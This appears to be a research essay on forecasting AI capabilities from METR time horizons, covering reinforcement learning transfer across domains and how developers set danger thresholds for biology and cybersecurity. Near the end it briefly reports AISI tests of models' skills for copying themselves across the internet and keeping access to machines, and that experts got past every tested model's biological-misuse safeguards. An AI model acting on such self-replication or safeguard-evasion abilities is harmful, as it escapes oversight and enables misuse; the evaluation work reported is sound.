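Epoch AI then looked at what remains after removing general ability. The second factor is only borderline significant when compared with random data, but it follows a recognisable pattern in which models score high if they are good at operating computers and carrying out multi-step tasks, and low if they are relatively better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, which is why the factor is called "Claudiness". Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional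 at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world.

After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor hides, but the arithmetic would produce a similar mean whatever the models are like. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the general factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Hard mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

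### Why a common factor doesn't prove equal growth

Correlations measure whether two scores rise together, and they ignore how fast each one rises. Suppose horizons double every 3 months in one domain and every 20 months in another. With t in months, the trends are

```
log₂ h₁ = a + t/3
log₂ h₂ = b + t/20
```

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3 months in one domain and every 20 months in another. The logarithms of both horizons rise linearly with time, so their correlation is exactly 1 and a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet after five years the first horizon is about a million times as long as it was, and the second is eight times as long.

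Krakauer's data show the same thing on a smaller scale. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 9 percentage points a year, while scores on the MATH benchmark rose by 34, and one factor still explained 90% of the variance. When he removed the time trend from each benchmark, the factor's share fell to 77%. So a model that is unusually good for its release date on one benchmark tends to be unusually good on the others. This is evidence of a shared cause, although that cause could be a larger training budget as easily as a single mental skill. The 77% figure can't show whether the benchmarks improve at equal rates, because he had already subtracted those rates.

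Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software can't settle the question either, because, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. GPT-6 Astra's higher score in mathematics than in software therefore shows that it is relatively better at mathematics, but not that AI has improved faster in mathematics.

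The choice of tests is another problem. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* points out that many popular benchmarks may agree because they measure the same thing. These studies also compare language models with one another, so they can't show whether a specialised driving system follows the general trend.

### Learning from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and making the behaviour behind its better attempts more likely. When a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded, nobody has to write out a solution or grade the work. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, describe a common version. The model answers the same question several times, eight in their mathematics experiments, and a checker usually gives each answer a reward R of 1 or 0. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

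```
A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets A = 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

A domain therefore suits this method if attempts take little compute, scoring is quick and reliable, and there are many tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, show how much domains differ in scoring and in the supply of usable tasks. They checked mathematics by comparing final answers and code by running tests, but for science they needed a second AI model to judge whether an answer matched the reference. They also dropped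 questions that a weak model nearly always got right and questions that a strong model never solved in 16 attempts. About a third of the mathematics problems passed their filters (54,000 of 162,000), compared with fewer than 2% of the science questions (3,600 of 232,000). They filtered science more strictly because its questions and checker were less reliable.

The table applies these conditions to domains from earlier sections.

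| Domain | An attempt requires | What scores it | Supply of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Text only | A program compares the final answer | Tens of thousands of past problems |
| Programming | Text and a place to run code safely | Tests run automatically | Tens of thousands of problems |
| Computer use | A virtual computer and many steps | Usually a script written for each task | Someone has to set up each task |
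| Driving | A car on the road, or a realistic simulator | Interventions and collisions, both rare | Plenty of miles but few failures |
| Designing AI evaluations | A long piece of open-ended work | Expert opinion | Few examples with agreed scores |

A model can practice much faster on a computer than on the road. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model on 92,000 tasks, going through them three times with 16 attempts at each task, for a total of 4.4 million attempts in about three days. If each attempt were an hour's drive, it would take about 61,000 cars driving day and night to finish in the same time.

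Tesla's owners do drive that much, but most of those miles contain little to learn from. At one critical disengagement every 340 miles, about 89% of hour-long drives have none, and each halving of the failure rate doubles the driving needed to find the next failure. A car also can't go back to the same junction eight times to compare eight ways of crossing it, and it can't safely try risky ones on a public road. Simulators allow repetition, but only in situations they reproduce accurately. These obstacles would explain slow growth in driving, but they don't prove that feedback is the cause, because driving also differs from software in who builds the systems and how much they invest.

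METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. It also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. If so, time horizons in the domains it compared grew faster than they would have in a random selection of domains, and the growth rates are similar partly because of how people choose what to measure.

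The timing of the software trend fits this account too. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the acceleration since 2024 to developers scaling up reinforcement learning, with a disproportionate focus on coding. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets. The doubling time of about 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown so far.

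### Does training in one domain help in others?

Developers' choices about which domains to train on matter more if the gains do not carry over to other domains. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 18 open models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. They compared each model with its earlier version on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they had been trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains.

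Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11 points on mathematics and 6 on code, but lost 0.3 points on a group of benchmarks covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. So training carried over between mathematics and code, but not to work that relies on background knowledge and interpretation.

Because those 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based questions. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points at mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two domains combined, although it improved at code. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-based reasoning includes the skills that mathematics needs, but this doesn't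 explain why the copy got worse at the kind of question it was trained on.

Cheng and colleagues offer a better explanation of why mathematics improves so readily. They trained copies of a model on 3,000 tasks from each of six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain, while performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables improved mainly with training in the same domain. They think models have already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out skills they already have, whereas in less familiar domains the model has to learn the skill itself. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains improved performance much less on the harder benchmarks.

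Other studies found more transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone carried over well to other tasks, but training models to imitate worked solutions did not. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic puzzles raised results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Both gains are in mathematics, however, so they don't contradict Hu and colleagues' finding about law and medicine.

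*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) challenges the training account more strongly. It trained models on ordinary chat requests and scored their replies with a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answers people would prefer. This improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with automatic checks. Checkable answers therefore can't be the only reason mathematics improves so easily, at least in small models. Training on mathematics helped open-ended tasks much less. Progress on those tasks required a reward model, and gains from an automatic checker levelled off whatever the requests were. This fits METR's results on tasks that need judgement.

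Transfer is lopsided even between mathematics and code. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several answers, and found that practice on mathematics helped with code much more than practice on code helped with mathematics. The paper attributes this partly to the checks on code, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests. Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment also found stronger transfer from mathematics to code.

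The experiments support a mixture of the two accounts. Skills seem to transfer among mathematics, code and some science, where METR found similar horizons, but much less to other domains. Most of the evidence, however, comes from models far smaller than those that set the horizon records. Large developers also train on many domains at once, and Cheng and colleagues found that training on a simple mixture of all six domains worked about as well as training on each one separately. A developer with enough tasks in every domain could therefore raise all the horizons together, even with little transfer.

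Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained for, to see whether the scores still follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

### Causes of a gap and causes of different growth

A domain can lag because something makes every task in it harder, or because models improve at it more slowly. In the first case, the horizon is shorter but doubles just as fast, as long as the added difficulty stays constant. For example, if the added difficulty divides a model's odds of success by 30 at every task length, the horizon is about 50 times shorter at METR's usual slope of 0.6.

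Poor vision and awkward controls shorten AI time horizons without changing how often they double. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have had the same effect in early computer-use tests. Human speed also has this effect. Evolution has made people very quick at recognising objects and moving through a room, so the measured horizons on such tasks are shorter.

Feedback, data and investment affect the growth rate instead. Suppose two domains start with equal horizons, and better training multiplies a model's odds of success by eight each year in the first domain and by two in the second. At a slope of 0.6, the horizon doubles every 3.5 months in the first domain and every 10.4 months in the second. The first horizon is five times as long as the second after one year and 25 times as long after two years.

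A handicap can also distort a domain's growth rate while developers are removing it. Suppose software horizons double every four months, computer-use horizons start out 50 times shorter, and developers remove the whole handicap over a year. Computer-use horizons would double about every six weeks during that year, then every four months afterward. A forecast based on that year alone would greatly overestimate later progress. A short run of data from a domain that is catching up, as computer use may be, is therefore weak evidence of its long-run growth rate.

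### How one domain can jump ahead

In one experiment on targeted training, Li and colleagues gave 10,000 CountDown puzzles to a 7-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. In each puzzle, the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CountDown puzzles | 24% | 67% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 69% | 72% |
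| HumanEval (programming) | 83% | 80% |
| ZebraLogicBench (logic puzzles) | 32% | 29% |

At a slope of 0.6, the improvement on CountDown equals about three doublings of the time horizon, or a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The programming scores alone would have shown a slight decline. CountDown is a single type of puzzle, and real work in any domain combines many skills, so 10,000 examples would rarely have such a large effect. But large developers can train on far more than 10,000 examples, and Epoch AI says they are investing heavily in specialised training tasks for particular industries.

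General progress can also make rapid improvement in a domain possible. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task has only a 15% chance of getting even one success in 16 tries, so most of the training time teaches it nothing. At a success rate of 10%, the chance is 81%. A domain may therefore improve slowly for years while general ability rises, and then quickly once models succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work, provided someone has built the tasks and the checker.

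Epoch AI's domain indices could show such a jump after a model's release if suitable benchmarks exist. A general index might not show it, because Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model can score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field.

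## Whether the software trend can warn of danger in other domains

Forecasters could use the software trend to estimate dangerous abilities that have no measured time horizon, such as making a biological weapon. They would need to know how far the dangerous domain lags behind software, and the ratio between the two growth rates would have to stay stable. The lag would also have to be long enough for people to act on the warning, and in hacking it was only two to three months.

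### From a gap to a lag

If horizons in two domains double at the same rate, the lag between them is

```
lag = doubling time × log₂(gap)
```

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the weaker domain is about 23 months behind, and at seven months per doubling it is about 40 months behind. Faster progress therefore shortens the warning time even if the gap stays 50-fold.

If the growth rates differ, the lag also depends on which horizon counts as dangerous. Suppose the software horizon is 100 minutes and doubles every four months, while the horizon in a dangerous domain is two minutes. The software horizon reaches eight hours about nine months later. The table shows when the other domain's horizon reaches eight hours.

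| Doubling time in the dangerous domain | Time from 2 minutes to 8 hours | Notice after software reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| 4 months | 32 months | 23 months |
| 6 months | 47 months | 38 months |
| 20 months | 13 years | Over 12 years |

If the other domain's horizon doubles every 20 months, it grows 1.5-fold a year while the software horizon grows eightfold, so the ratio between them grows about fivefold a year. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the horizon in the dangerous domain grows as it does in contest mathematics or as it does in driving can't tell whether the danger is one year away or twelve.

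Uncertainty in human task times alone could make the measured gap wrong by a factor of 5.3, or almost ten months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A measured 50-fold gap could therefore mean a lag of anywhere from 13 to 32 months, and a measured fivefold gap might be no gap at all.

### Which success rate is dangerous?

The table's eight-hour target and 50% success rate are both arbitrary. Someone who can retry many times may need a much lower success rate. With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Retries help less than this in practice, because models tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. Models reach 10% success on tasks of a given length about 15 months before they reach 50%, assuming METR's usual slope of 0.6 and horizons that double every four months.

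METR's January note on the limits of time horizons says that some other tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. On the same curve, models would reach that rate about 26 months after they reach 50%. The same software trend can therefore give dates more than three years apart for tasks of the same length, depending on how serious a failure would be.

### When people get the warning

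The table counts warning time from when software reaches an eight-hour horizon, but people may not know this has happened until later. Between May and November 2026, METR could give only a lower bound for the longest software horizon. It needed harder tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in an update whose title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". Those six months are longer than software's lead over hacking.

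Their update also covers only public models. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Staff at those companies can see a new ability coming before outsiders can, and if they use an unreleased model internally, some of the risk arrives before its release.

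### Do other domains keep pace with software?

METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain where it could measure a trend, but warned that its evidence came from a limited range of benchmarks, especially ones in domains that AI is relatively good at. The benchmarks barely test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

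Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts more weight on the differences in horizon length. In *Where's my ten minute AGI*, he argues that horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude between tasks, and that remote work of any kind makes up only about 35% of tasks in the US economy by some measures. For example, a similar analysis would have given chess programs horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, although Ho notes that the assumed link between chess ratings and human time is speculative. Anyone who used chess as a proxy for other work would have expected broad automation decades too early.

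Ho also thinks that many short tasks resist automation because models lack context. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but a model may lack information about what its user has agreed to or how she prefers to phrase things. This objection is weaker for dangerous tasks that require little context. For example, a hacker who finds a flaw in widely used software doesn't need to know much about any particular victim.

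Thomas Kwa of METR replied that he broadly agreed about domains and that growth rates also vary significantly. But when a reader suggested that AI would improve more slowly on benchmarks closer to economic value, he predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor and that AI would improve on them at similar rates. If he is right, a forecaster could measure the gap once and then rely on the software trend.

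Since then, rough estimates for computer use have fit his prediction, but METR's figures for driving have not. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark tasks and real ones is widening even within AI research, although this argument depends on a slope estimated very imprecisely from OpenAI's data. A constant gap is a reasonable first guess for a new domain, but it is too uncertain to be the only basis for a safety decision.

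### Is the software trend itself sound?

Witkin argues that the human completion times behind METR's chart are too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task. He also checked 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks for solutions that models might have seen in training. Eleven families had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks.

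Readers told Witkin that such faults would not change the growth rate, because they affect every model alike. He replied that the errors may depend on task length. Specialists might be no faster than METR's contractors on very short tasks but much faster on long ones, in which case METR has overestimated both the range of task lengths and the growth rate.

The size of this effect depends partly on the range of task lengths, which is about 13.3 doublings for METR's original tasks. If specialists were 5 times faster on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, a measured doubling time of 7 months would rise to 8.5 months after correction. If they were 18 times faster on the longest tasks, the largest gap METR found between contractors and its own maintainers, the corrected doubling time would be about 10 months, and horizons would still more than double each year.

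Witkin also cites a fault with the opposite effect. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that time would shorten those tasks relative to the long ones, so growth would look somewhat faster.

Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included that uncertainty and the intervals widened only slightly, but it couldn't rule out the kind of difference between short and long tasks that Witkin's argument about specialists depends on. AISI wrote its own hacking tasks, which makes it less likely that models had seen the answers, and still found a doubling time of under five months.

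If Witkin is right about specialists, people who use the software chart to decide when to prepare for danger will mostly prepare too early. If his stronger claim is right and the chart contains no usable signal, nobody can treat it as evidence of safety either.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, responded to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026). He pointed out that METR's chart covers only software and requires only 50% success. He expected Mythos Preview to score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that AI can do.

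He also thinks much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, which probably work best in programming and mathematics. If so, the software trend should be a better guide to hacking than to laboratory work, because a program can often check whether an attack worked.

No exponential trend lasts forever, and Marcus compares extrapolating the chart to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. But a forecast for a dangerous domain may not require the trend to last long. Going from two minutes to eight hours takes eight doublings, and software horizons have doubled about 16 times since GPT-2 if the newest models have reached a working week. Eight doublings is therefore not an absurd number for laboratory skills, though the software trend doesn't show that they will happen.

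Forecasts also depend on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. METR notes that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, different assumptions about this can move the predicted arrival of the first AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. The uncertainty is therefore large even for software, without extending the forecast to another domain.

One of Witkin's readers recalled Marcus predicting that the exponential trend wouldn't extend beyond software, and thought METR's comparison had probably refuted that prediction. That is a fair conclusion for mathematics and science questions, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the trend extends to physical work or to tasks without checkable answers.

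### What researchers measure in biology and chemistry

No established series of time horizons covers abilities related to biological or chemical weapons. METR listed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, as one of the benchmarks it would like to collect human completion times for. A time horizon based on ProtocolQA would still measure only how well models answer questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' knowledge directly, using private sets of chemistry and biology questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions. For biology, AISI gives 38% in one place and an average of 40 to 50% in another. AISI first saw a model beat the biology experts in 2024. Later models have far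 surpassed them, and chemistry is catching up fast.

AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and help when an experiment goes wrong, and it reports considerable progress on both over two years. It does not convert these results into the time a person would need for the same tasks.

The most direct evidence about laboratory work comes from a 2026 randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. They compared 153 novices, some with help from AI models and some without, and found no significant difference on the main outcome.

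That result doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and 10% of the novices without AI succeeded. A trial with 153 people would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the success rate to about 28%. It would probably miss a rise to 20%, even though doubling the number of people who can do something dangerous would matter a great deal.

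The trial also used models from mid-2025. Since then, the best software horizon has grown roughly 20-fold, from about two hours to a reported working week, but nobody can calculate from that how much the novices' success rate would change. A new trial with current models would be much more informative than any extrapolation from software.

Risk also depends on a model's safeguards, which time horizons don't measure. AISI's experts needed about 40 times longer to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse than another's, although the two models came out only six months apart. A more capable model can therefore be harder to misuse than an older one, though AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

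### Why human time fits laboratory work badly

METR's horizons describe a model working alone. In a laboratory, a person may do the physical work while a model advises her, so it is important to measure how much more she achieves with its help. That depends on what she already knows, what she thinks to ask and whether she can recognise bad advice. RAND's comparison of chatbots and agents in hacking showed that the form of the help matters too.

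Even in software, researchers can't easily estimate from a time horizon how much an AI system benefits its user. METR says they would need to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. It adds that a system that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

Another problem is whose time to measure. A practised scientist might finish a delicate step in ten minutes that a novice can't do reliably even after weeks of training. Under METR's convention, this would be a ten-minute task, but that figure leaves out the training, which is the obstacle for the novice. Timing the novice instead would mostly measure how fast she learns.

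Laboratory work also includes waiting. Cells may need days to grow but only a few minutes of a person's work. Including the wait makes the task look very long, but the working time alone doesn't reflect that a mistake on the first day may not show until the last.

Physical skill can lag far behind knowledge, too. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, but did not describe the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, METR estimated a software horizon of nearly five hours, almost 150 times as long.

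When a project needs several skills, the weakest one can determine whether it succeeds. Suppose a plan has three independent stages, with a 95%, 90% and 5% chance of success. The whole plan has about a 4% chance of success. Perfecting the first two stages raises this only to 5%, but raising the third to 50% makes the plan ten times as likely to work. A proxy that tracks only the first two stages would miss this larger improvement.

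AISI found this kind of unevenness when it tested the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines.

### How developers set their thresholds

The main AI developers set most of their safety thresholds by domain, so a long software horizon doesn't by itself cross a biology threshold. Anthropic built its original policy of September 2023 on if-then commitments. For example, if a model's abilities in biology could help someone create dangerous weapons, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

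In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and the other for dramatically accelerating progress. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends industry-wide mitigations at each capability threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

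The AI research threshold is the closest of these to a general trigger, because faster research could improve models in every domain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She bases this on METR's investigation of Anthropic's internal data and her reading of the policy, not on the software chart.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. Only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a model that pursues its own goals.

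In that version, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, the ability closest to what METR's chart measures, as a "Research Category", an area that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the criteria for a tracked category. A model could therefore have a very long horizon without reaching a threshold for autonomy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 version, also sets thresholds by domain and calls them critical capability levels.

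In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for its Astra model. The announcement cites expert assessments, along with internal evaluations that showed significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. The coding gains might have prompted someone to look at hacking, but OpenAI needed evidence about hacking itself to apply its cybersecurity threshold.

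### When to start testing

Domain thresholds work only if someone has built the tests, and the software trend can help developers decide when to start building them. The safest assumption is that the dangerous domain does not lag behind software. If a test takes five months to build and horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 2.6-fold while it is being built. Developers would have to start when the software horizon reached about three hours to have the test ready before the dangerous domain could reach eight hours. For a safeguard that takes a year to build, they would have to start when the software horizon reached about 48 minutes.

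If the dangerous domain turns out to lag far behind software, the developer has paid for a test earlier than necessary, which is usually a much smaller loss than discovering a dangerous ability after release. Developers therefore don't need to know the size of the gap, which is hard to measure, before they begin testing.

By late 2026, however, software horizons had passed both of these levels, so the chart can no longer help developers decide when to begin testing, but it can still help them decide how often to retest. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold between yearly tests and about twofold between tests four months apart. Targeted training could produce a faster jump in one domain, so a developer should also retest after training a model specifically on biology or hacking. Anthropic's assessment of risks from misaligned models lists the possibility that relevant abilities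 change suddenly with scale, which is another reason not to rely on a fixed schedule.

Using a short software horizon as evidence of safety is much riskier, because it assumes that no dangerous ability is more advanced than software ability. Biology knowledge is a counterexample. In 2024, when AISI first tested a model that outscored biology PhD holders on its questions, the best software horizon was only about 39 minutes.
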